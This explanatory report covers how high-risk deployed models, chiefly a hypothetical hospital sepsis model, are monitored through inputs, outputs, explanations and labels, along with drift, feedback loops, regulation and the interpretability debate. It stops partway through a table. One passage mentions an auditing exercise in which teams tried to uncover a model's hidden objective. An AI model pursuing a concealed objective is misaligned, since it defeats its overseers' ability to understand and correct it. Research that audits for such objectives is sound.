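# Why high-performing models are hard to monitor in high-risk deployments, and what explanation methods can add

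## What monitoring a deployed model involves

A deployed model is a trained machine-learning model whose outputs people or other software act on. Before deployment, its developers test it on data for which they already know the right answers. Monitoring is repeated measurement after deployment to check whether the model still works as intended. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses a broader definition that includes any type of measurement after deployment. A deployment is high-risk if the model's errors can seriously harm people's health, rights, livelihood or safety. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) names hiring, lending, criminal justice, healthcare and education as typical settings.

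A hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 patients a month. About 30 of them (3%) develop sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and a delay of hours matters. The hospital has bought a model that uses each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to compute a risk score every hour, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. In the vendor's tests, the model had a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flagged four in five of the patients who had sepsis. In an ordinary month, it should flag 24 of the 30 and miss 6. It also flags 96 patients who do not have sepsis, so one alert in five is correct (a positive predictive value of 20%). These proportions are realistic. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a live hospital model that covered 2,625 patients in three months, of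 whom 86 (3.3%) deteriorated.

A year after the purchase, the hospital wants to know whether the model still catches 24 in 30.

### Four signals

The staff in charge of the model can monitor its inputs, its outputs, explanations of how particular inputs led to particular scores, and outcomes once labels arrive. A label is the true answer, here whether the patient developed sepsis. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) made an early case for combining these in production in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, a workshop paper by engineers at Seldon, a deployment software company. They argued that teams have to watch inputs and outputs as stand-ins for labels, which seldom arrive in time for live data. They thought explanations could help someone decide whether to trust the model's prediction for an unusual case. They also acknowledged that relating the stand-ins to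 the model's actual performance was still an open research problem.

A model's inputs are available immediately for every patient, and monitoring them is the best way to catch broken data. A model will usually go on producing scores from corrupted inputs. Shergadwala and colleagues give the example of a measurement that switches from feet to yards. Similarly, a new hospital analyser that reports lactate in mg/dL instead of mmol/L would multiply every lactate value by nine. Some models include a check on their inputs. COMPOSER, the sepsis model that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" and gives them no score. But some input changes are harmless, and monitoring can miss harmful changes when the inputs still look normal. Small changes also take a lot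 of data to detect. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a drift test on batches of 500 chest X-rays never came near significance, however much the researchers increased the share of male patients. With 4,000 images, it did after a 40% increase.

Outputs are just as quick to collect. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a widely used sepsis model, made by the health-records company Epic, in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan had already complained of too many alerts, and the university switched the alerts off in April 2020. The counts don't show whether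 the model had become less accurate, which the study did not measure. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Monitoring outputs can show a hospital that something has changed and that nurses are getting more alarms, which may be reason enough to act, but it can't show whether the cause is a worse model or sicker patients.

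Of the four signals, only outcomes directly measure what the hospital cares about. They are also the hardest to get, for reasons explained below.

Explanations are the least familiar signal. The common kind, a feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the score. Averaged over a month, attributions might show that the sepsis score now depends mainly on lactate instead of temperature and blood pressure, even though the number of alerts has hardly changed. Neither input counts nor alert counts would reveal this directly. Judging whether the new reliance is a mistake takes a clinician or a set of labels. Software computes attributions from the model and its inputs alone, so they do not show who actually fell ill. Later mathematical results make this limit exact. Attributions can also misdescribe the model. Shergadwala and colleagues cite work in which tiny changes to an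 input drastically changed the explanation.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Drift is any change over time in the data a deployed model receives, compared with its training data. Suppose the hospital opens a ward for the elderly, so the average age rises and more patients arrive with weak kidneys. An 80-year-old with a given set of readings is still as likely to have sepsis as before. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. The model may still do worse if its training data included few patients like these.

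Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test only when a patient worried them, and the model learned to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital then makes the test routine for every admission, an order no longer indicates a doctor's worry, so the same input implies a different risk of sepsis. This is concept shift, a change in p(y|x). An input monitor would detect this case because the number of tests jumps. It would detect nothing if the hospital instead revised its criteria for diagnosing sepsis, because the patients, readings and alerts would look the same as before and only the diagnoses would change.

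*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reproduces this blind spot in a simulation. Statistical tests on the most predictive input features were far from significant, even at the level of drift the researchers considered the classifier's breaking point. In real hospitals, this kind of drift rarely occurs alone. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) points out that a change in practice or coding can alter the inputs and the definition of the outcome at the same time, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of shift usually occur together.

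Drift can make a sepsis model miss more cases and raise more false alarms. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model trained on intensive-care data from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients in the later period, the model missed one more case among the 11 with sepsis, a loss of about nine percentage points of sensitivity, and raised 7 more false alarms among the 89 without. The lost sensitivity is serious for the patients concerned, but nobody on the ward would notice it by eye.

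### Why labels come late, cost money and change under the model's influence

In online advertising, a label arrives within seconds, because the user either clicks or doesn't. A sepsis label takes days at best, and other outcomes take far longer. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested the effect of label delay on a simulated detector that raises an alarm when precision drops more than 5% below its starting level. Drift worsened in 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. The alarm lagged by several steps when labels were a week late and never went off when they were a month late, partly because the 20 steps lasted only about 33 days. But any monitor that depends on labels, including one in a hospital, describes the model as it was one label delay ago.

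Somebody also has to produce the label, which for SEP-1, the US quality measure for sepsis care, has traditionally meant a 63-step manual review of the patient's chart. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) followed a language model that does this review automatically at the University of California San Diego. Repeated runs on the same patient and question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but 88.4% of the time on whether the patient had severe sepsis, the most important question for a sepsis monitor. Runs can also agree on a wrong answer. Human reviewers disagree too, as Klaise and colleagues note about medical images, so some label noise remains whether a person or a model does the review.

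The harder problem is that the model's alerts can change the outcomes later used as its labels. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see the alert and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall. In the records the alert then looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate because the treatment it prompted worked.

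In the hospital example, suppose early antibiotics stop the illness in 8 of the 24 patients whom the model correctly flags in a month, before anyone can diagnose sepsis. The records then contain 16 flagged cases and 6 missed ones, a sensitivity of 73%, although the model's performance has not changed. Staff also look harder for sepsis in patients with an alert, which can cause the opposite error. Suppose 3 of the 6 cases the model misses are never diagnosed. On its own, this would raise the recorded sensitivity to 24 out of 27, or 89%. With both errors, the recorded sensitivity is 16 out of 19, or 84%, which is reassuringly close to the vendor's figure, but only by coincidence.

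Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, studied this problem for a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital. When clinicians treat the patients whom the model rates as high-risk, the observed positive predictive value is too low and the negative predictive value (the share of low-risk predictions that prove correct) is too high. In their simulations, a monitor that ignored this effect was the fastest to detect some changes and among the slowest to detect others. One remedy is to randomise which patients get the treatment, which many hospitals would refuse to do for sepsis. Another is to weight patients by how likely staff were to treat them, but this fails if staff always follow the model, because no untreated high-risk patients are left for comparison. Staff are more likely to always follow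 the model when it is more accurate.

A deployed model can harm patients even while its measured accuracy holds steady. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor predicted survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, which fits the model's predictions, so its measured ability to rank patients by risk stays the same or improves. The paper also proves, for a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no patient feature, that if a model's predicted risks match observed rates both before and after deployment, using it changed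 no outcomes, so it was useless for the treatment decision. A fall in measured accuracy can therefore be a sign that the model improved outcomes, and an outcome monitor has to record what staff did about each alert as well as what happened to the patient.

### How many patients it takes to see a fall

Even with perfect, immediate labels, the hospital would have to wait to tell whether the model had gotten worse. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the model would miss about 9 of 30 sepsis patients in a month instead of about 6, and three extra misses could easily be chance.

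The standard formula for the number of cases needed appears in the manual for Stata's *power oneproportion*, a command in a statistics package. Let p₀ be the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. For a 5% two-sided test (a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting apparent changes in either direction) with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real), it gives, to a close approximation:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

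With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.70 this is [(0.784 + 0.386) / 0.10]², or about 137. All 137 must be patients with sepsis, because sensitivity is the proportion of those patients that the model detects. The total number of patients needed is 137 divided by the prevalence. *Sample Size Calculator*, from NIVEDI, an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, describes this step as "still routinely overlooked". At 3% prevalence the total is about 4,570 patients, which takes more than four months to reach at 1,000 admissions a month. In that time, a model with 70% sensitivity misses about 41 patients with sepsis, where the hospital expected 27.

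The live model with 86 events in three months would have needed nearly five months. More specific questions require much more data. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, calculates that 26,580 patients are needed to estimate a sensitivity and specificity of 70% with an interval five points wide at 5% prevalence. Checking whether sensitivity has fallen in a group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, with the same rate of sepsis, would take almost four years instead of four and a half months.

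These figures assume a single test at the end of the wait. In practice, a monitor would add up the evidence patient by patient and raise an alarm when the running total crosses a limit, as in the cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts that Feng and colleagues adapt. Such a chart can catch a large, sudden fall in performance much earlier, but it cannot make up for the shortage of cases when the fall is modest. That shortage is much of the reason signals that need no labels are appealing.

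### Three senses of opacity

People call a model opaque when it is too complex to follow, when its vendor withholds it, or when nobody has recorded what it did. These problems have largely different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

A familiar obstacle to monitoring a model is its complexity, which explanation methods address. A neural network may combine its inputs through millions of weights, and Klaise and colleagues say that even trained data scientists do not understand the inner workings of many models.

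Vendors withhold the details of their models for commercial reasons, even when the models are simple. A sepsis score could be a sum of ten weighted readings that a nurse could work out on paper, but the hospital can't check it if the vendor keeps the weights secret. Vendors also change their products. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes work at the University of California San Francisco on AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes. Updates there often come unannounced, with little information about how the drafts will change. The researchers compared the drafts and the doctors' corrections before and after one known update, and found that the notes had become more concise and that doctors restructured them less often. They could have learned much of this from the vendor if a contract had required it to announce and describe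 its changes.

Missing records may be the easiest cause of opacity to fix. According to Noori and colleagues, medicine has no standard way to record who uses an AI model, for whom, when and how. They propose one, MedLog, which stores the inputs, outputs, model version, later outcome and other details of every use. At the University Hospital of Bern, they applied it to BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care. Among patients whose circulation was about to fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the age of the latest laboratory result rose from under 2 hours to over 22 hours. A doctor would take the falling score to mean that the patient was at less risk, when it reflected only stale data. BEACON's developers had anticipated this effect and tested for it before deployment, but they found only a minor one because their analysis left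 out the time points where blood pressure or lactate readings were missing.

A good average score shows how often a model is right, but not whether its reasons for being right will hold elsewhere. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, which drew on 13 clinical datasets, found that the usual training and testing methods overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average, because the models had learned features specific to the data used. The score also applies only to the version tested, which an unannounced update can replace. *KAISEN* (2026) warns that a model's fairness between groups can degrade while its overall performance appears stable. Problems in small groups are especially easy to miss. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. For evening appointments, the model predicted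 that 31.7% of patients would not turn up, but 58.5% did not. Those appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions, too few to noticeably change the overall score.

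## What regulators require of monitoring and what practitioners report

People who run deployed models report many of the same difficulties as the hospital, including late labels, secretive vendors and no agreed way to tell when a model has become worse. Lawmakers and regulators have still written rules that require monitoring, and some of these rules also call for explanations.

### What practitioners told NIST

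In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops on monitoring. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and the third had 157 participants, mostly from academia, outside evaluators and companies that deploy AI. In all, about 200 experts from outside government took part. Rao and colleagues did not record the sessions, so they worked from notes. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. Rao and colleagues focused on generative AI, but they consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

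Rao and colleagues distinguish six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, which is what the hospital wants to know about its figure of 24 in 30. Operational monitoring covers the infrastructure, such as an outage that stops the hourly scores. Human-factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system, such as whether nurses have stopped reading the alerts. The other three are security, compliance, and large-scale impacts on human wellbeing. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which they take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic.

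Participants and papers both described a lack of visibility into what data went into models, what components they contain and how they reason. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A vendor's contractual privacy commitments to one customer may also stop it from sharing usage logs with anyone else.

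Participants said they had no standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Another was unsure what a team should do after a monitor finds an anomaly. Rao and colleagues add that useful methods may already exist in other fields under other names.

Competition makes these problems worse. Participants described a "move fast and break things" attitude among developers, even where failure has serious consequences. Vendors have little reason to build monitoring, which is an extra feature, unless customers will pay for it. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, and they treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. One reviewed paper predicts a "monitorability tax", meaning that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to be able to monitor it.

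The workshops are good evidence that these difficulties exist, but poor evidence of how common they are. The participants already had an interest in monitoring, and the published findings do not include the number who raised each difficulty.

### Which problems have tools, and which have tested ones

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 37 academic publications and 57 items of "gray literature", which here means preprints, company documentation and tool websites. Two reviewers screened 6,860 unique search results, then followed citations to find more. The review lists 19 challenges and counts how many of the 94 sources report each one and how many offer an approach to at least one aspect of it.

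| Challenge | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing some aspect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between monitoring goals, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Late or missing labels | 15 | 8 |
| Poor alerts and badly set thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| No accepted monitoring standards | 9 | 2 |
| Monitoring results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

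The challenge reported most often, in 31 sources, is finding which part of a system caused a problem. Few approaches help with this directly. A rise in the hospital's alerts might come from the model, the laboratory's analyser, the software that converts units or the patients themselves. Most monitoring tools track only some of these possible causes, and none of the 94 sources covers all of them.

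Model opacity comes fourth. Seventeen sources report that models are black boxes or behave unpredictably, which makes failures harder to detect and investigate. Existing approaches include logging a language model's prompts and answers, inspecting its reasoning text, and using feature attributions to analyse failures afterwards. Most of this work concerns language models and the agents built on them. The open problems that Naveed and colleagues list include explaining individual outputs from traditional models in production, such as one patient's sepsis score, and detecting previously unseen kinds of failure.

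The right-hand column counts sources that present an approach or tool, whether or not it has been shown to work. Of these 78 sources, 45 include no formal evaluation, and most of those are vendors' websites. Another 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report evaluations of monitoring in live production. Thirty sources offer help with interpreting results, which could mean that tool makers have largely met this need, or only that many of them advertise such help.

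The left-hand column is also biased, because about two-thirds of all mentions of a challenge come from papers and websites that present an approach or tool, and their writers have a reason to stress the problem they claim to solve. The rest come from interviews, surveys, focus groups and a workshop with practitioners, who have less reason to do so. Only two of the 94 sources monitor concept shift, the kind of drift that can leave inputs and alerts looking normal, and this finding does not depend on anyone's account of their needs.

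### How organisations use explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people and found that most organisations using explanation methods used them to help engineers debug models. Few showed explanations to the people the models affected. The researchers concluded that organisations should decide who an explanation is for and what it should achieve before choosing a method.

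In *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021) drew on their own projects as practitioners at the European Central Bank, including a model that looks for errors in a securities database. They separate the needs of engineers, business experts, senior decision-makers and end users. In monitoring, an engineer needs to know whether drift has hurt the model's performance, while a business expert needs to judge whether some outside event explains the drift. A hospital would divide the work in the same way. A data scientist could see that lactate values had risen, but a clinician would be more likely to know that a new surgical ward had opened.

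Mougan and colleagues also describe a problem that explanations create. When engineers retrain a model on newer data to keep it accurate, its explanation for the same case may change. In their notation, E₀(f(xᵢ)) ≠ Eₙ(f(xᵢ)), where xᵢ is the unchanged case, f is the model, and E₀ and Eₙ are the explanations before and after retraining. For example, the sepsis model might attribute a patient's high score mainly to lactate in March and mainly to temperature in April, with identical readings. Somebody has to investigate the change because it might reflect a real improvement, a new fault or an unstable explanation method. They offer this as a lesson from experience and did not measure how often it happens.

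In manufacturing, monitoring was common, but explanation tools were less so. For *MLOps* (the term for running machine learning in production), Faubel and Schmid (2024) interviewed staff at three large European industrial companies between August 2022 and February 2023. All three had dedicated teams for deploying models. One interviewee described a power-plant console that displays measurements but leaves the operator to interpret them. A data scientist at another company called its monitoring "very basic" and said that it could include explanation tools, but that the company had not developed this much.

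Another interviewee gave an example of the diagnosis problem from Naveed and colleagues' review. As a plant ages and its valves wear, a model's performance slowly changes, and "you never know if it's really a problem of the model itself". Faubel and Schmid chose companies they already knew and trusted, and a contact at each company picked the interviewees. The companies also had mature practices, so others at the time probably used explanation tools even less. Adoption may well have grown since.

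In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 financial firms about their use of AI. Of these, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own. This suggests that, besides complexity, firms are limited by secrecy and distance from the developer, which better explanation methods do little to address. Because firms rated themselves and were not tested, the share that completely understood their AI may be lower than 34%.

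### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of the laws considered here. It imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. In the sepsis example, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. "High-risk" is a legal category in the Act, with two main branches. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

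The table sorts the main rules by whether they require an explanation, a record of performance or both. It also includes the US rules for medical devices and the UK rule for banks described below.

| Rule | Who must act | Explanation | Performance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Yes: information that lets deployers interpret outputs | In part: stated accuracy and known limits |
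| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, for the deployer's overseers | In part: overseers must be able to interpret outputs | No, but overseers must be able to spot anomalies |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | No | Yes: monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | No | Yes: performance data over the system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Yes: to a person affected by a decision | No |
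| US device rules | Manufacturer | Not in general | Yes: incident reports and tests of planned updates |
| UK model-risk rules for banks | Bank | In part: explainability affects a model's risk rating | Yes: monitoring against set thresholds |

Articles 13 and 14 leave providers considerable freedom. The instructions for use must describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one example of what an overseer might use. Neither article names an explanation method or sets a standard of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A provider could plausibly comply by using an interpretable model without any post-hoc explanation.

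Monitoring under Articles 26 and 72 depends on cooperation between the hospital, which knows which patients developed sepsis, and the vendor, which knows how the model works and when it last changed. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions and to pass on relevant information. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse performance data, which may come from deployers. But a performance record can satisfy the wording of the law and still mislead. For example, a monitoring report could include the hospital's distorted sensitivity figure of 84%, and Article 72 does not specify how to correct it.

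Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. An applicant refused a loan after a credit-scoring model rates them badly could therefore ask for an explanation. A patient whose sepsis was missed by a model generally could not ask for one under this article if the model is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

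Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists credit scoring under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one, so a sepsis model sold as a high-risk medical device would have until August 2028 to comply.

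According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 13, 14 and 26. Articles 72 and 86 are in a later chapter, but in practice they probably follow the same timetable, because they concern only systems that the Act classes as high-risk and the rule for classing them is in Chapter III.

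The delay was partly meant to give standards bodies time to write technical standards. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to make the dates depend on the standards, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus mainly bought time, with changes "more cosmetic than real".

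The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and concentrates on performance. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. They can ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application for each one.

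In US law, explanations matter mainly for deciding whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A readable score may therefore be exempt where a black-box model would not be. In such a case, transparency replaces the regulator's check on performance, and much then depends on clinicians noticing when a recommendation has a bad basis.

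*Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026), a magazine feature on medical AI, reports that the UK, the EU and the US each spent 2026 shifting oversight from the approval process towards real-world use. Harvey thinks this could benefit patients, but only with proper enforcement and funding. A participant at the NIST workshops raised a related worry, asking how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common.

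UK bank regulation links performance and explanation more closely. A supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Under it, banks should monitor their models against thresholds for acceptable performance. They should also consider how explainable a model is when they assess its complexity and risk, so a model that is harder to explain may face stricter checks. Explanation has a more modest role here than in Article 86, because the bank owes it to its own risk managers and supervisors, not to the customer.

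### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

The AI Act does not name any explanation methods, so providers have to work out which ones might satisfy it. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to do this for ten explainable AI (XAI) methods that are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs. They chose methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent survey papers, with an allowance for very new work. A legal expert on the team then translated the Act's wording into properties explanations should have.

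For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation must be faithful, stable and short. A faithful explanation includes all the features that influenced the output and no others. Explanations are stable if similar cases get similar ones. They counted resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement. Explanations in the technical documentation that providers must prepare under Article 11 should be detailed but need not be short.

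They rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property and divided by 5. They then averaged the ratings within each group of properties, giving a mandatory property a weight of 1 and a partial one a weight of 0.5. The final score is the plain average of the groups. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, came first for Article 86:

(1.00 for faithfulness + 0.80 for robustness + 0.60 for brevity) / 3 = 0.80

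SHAP also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14, at 0.84, and for Article 11, at 0.76. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model around a single case. By the same calculation, it scores only 0.40 for Article 86.

Averaging the scores can hide poor stability. Anchors, the second-place method, produces short if-then rules and scored 0.68 for Article 86 even though its stability rating was 1 out of 5. Its robustness was only (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.33, but full marks for brevity raised the average. The search behind Anchors is partly random, so a loan applicant who asked twice might receive two different rules for the same refusal. If stability is mandatory, as Sovrano and colleagues say, requiring a minimum score for it would make more sense than averaging.

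The ratings are the least certain part. ChatGPT produced first estimates from the team's guidelines, and the authors then changed every estimate after reviewing the literature. They did not run the methods on a model. SHAP's top rating for faithfulness applies to exact Shapley values, and they note that the approximations can be less faithful. In their sensitivity check, they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found the same rankings, but they did not vary the ratings. They present the scores as a guide to promising methods and say that a high score does not prove compliance.

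It is also debatable how much of Article 86 a feature attribution could satisfy. A loan applicant might learn from an attribution that income and missed payments drove the score, but not whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could overrule it. That is part of the system's role in the decision, and the information has to come from the bank's own records. Although Sovrano and colleagues reasonably infer that an explanation must be faithful, Article 86 itself requires only that it be clear and meaningful. An applicant has no obvious way to tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible.

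The surveys and interviews show that practitioners want to see more of how their models work, and that some organisations use explanation tools while others have barely started. The rules specify who will owe an explanation to whom. None of these sources tested whether an explanation accurately described a particular model or helped anyone notice that a model was failing. Testing this requires experiments in which the researchers already know what is wrong with the model.

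## Whether higher performance comes at the cost of transparency

Participants at the NIST workshops blamed competition for weak monitoring, and many people believe that the pursuit of performance also makes models opaque. That belief combines two claims. The technical claim is that the most accurate models are necessarily ones that people cannot read. The claim about incentives is that a readable model might do just as well, but developers rewarded for accuracy won't pay to build one. If accurate models must be opaque, the hospital with the sepsis model has to choose between catching more cases and understanding its model. If the obstacle is incentives, the hospital could demand a readable model in the purchase contract and lose little accuracy.

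### Breiman's case and Rudin's reply

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), by the statistician Leo Breiman, is the best-known statement of the claim that more accurate models tend to be harder to interpret. Most statisticians, he wrote, assumed a simple equation for how their data arose and then fitted it. He thought they should judge a model by how well it predicts new cases, whatever its form. He compared single decision trees, which a person can follow as a chain of yes-or-no questions, with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. A single tree misclassified 12.4% of printed letters, while a forest misclassified 3.4%. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

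Breiman's results for medical data were less dramatic. On a diabetes dataset, the forest's error rate was 24.2%, against 25.3% for the tree. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability), a difference of eight patients. Breiman still valued understanding, and argued that an accurate model is a better source of information about the world than an inaccurate one that is easy to read. He thought analysts could extract this information afterwards, using what are now called post-hoc methods.

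In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For data with meaningful columns, such as age or lactate, she says that complex and simple models often perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the data properly. She criticises a widely copied chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no units and isn't based on a dataset. She also objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with the latest neural networks.

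Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The example shows that defendants do not get more accurate predictions in return for COMPAS's secrecy. It is weaker evidence about the best black-box models, because COMPAS is not very accurate.

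Rudin's more general argument is that an analyst who can read a first model will notice a miscoded column or an implausible rule, fix it and train again. Benchmarks usually leave out this process because they test every algorithm on the same fixed data. If Rudin is right, benchmark results understate how well a readable model can perform in practice.

### A readable model of pneumonia risk

The main readable rival to black-box models on medical records is the generalized additive model, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986. It has the form

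g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value, b₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve that training fits to one input xⱼ. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, and the function g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Suppose the hospital's sepsis model had this form, with b₀ = −3.5, which corresponds to a risk of about 3%. For one patient, the lactate curve adds 1.2, the temperature curve 0.5 and the age curve 0.3. The total is −1.5, or a risk of about 18%. A nurse can see exactly where the rise came from, and a clinician can check the whole lactate curve on a single graph before the model scores any patients. But because each input contributes separately, a plain additive model cannot represent that a fever matters more in an 80-year-old than in a 30-year-old.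 A later version, GA²M, adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, which analysts can draw as coloured grids.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) tested these models on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A 1990s project that included Caruana had worked on the same problem, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Its best model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

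Another team on the project used the same data to train a program that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew this rule was dangerous as a guide to treatment, but the pattern in the data was real. The hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model relying on this pattern would have recommended sending these patients home.

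The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check. The researchers could have removed asthma from its inputs, but they worried more about similar patterns that the rule learner had not exposed. They therefore decided to use logistic regression on patients, despite its much lower score.

No ordinary test would have found this fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals, where doctors also treated people with asthma aggressively, so the asthma rule raised the model's score. Deploying the model would then have caused a concept shift by changing the treatment that made the rule true. The shift would first have appeared in the labels as patient deaths.

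Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data, which covered 14,199 patients and had 46 inputs. They also predicted readmission within 30 days for a much larger group of patients, using 3,956 inputs.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---:|---:|
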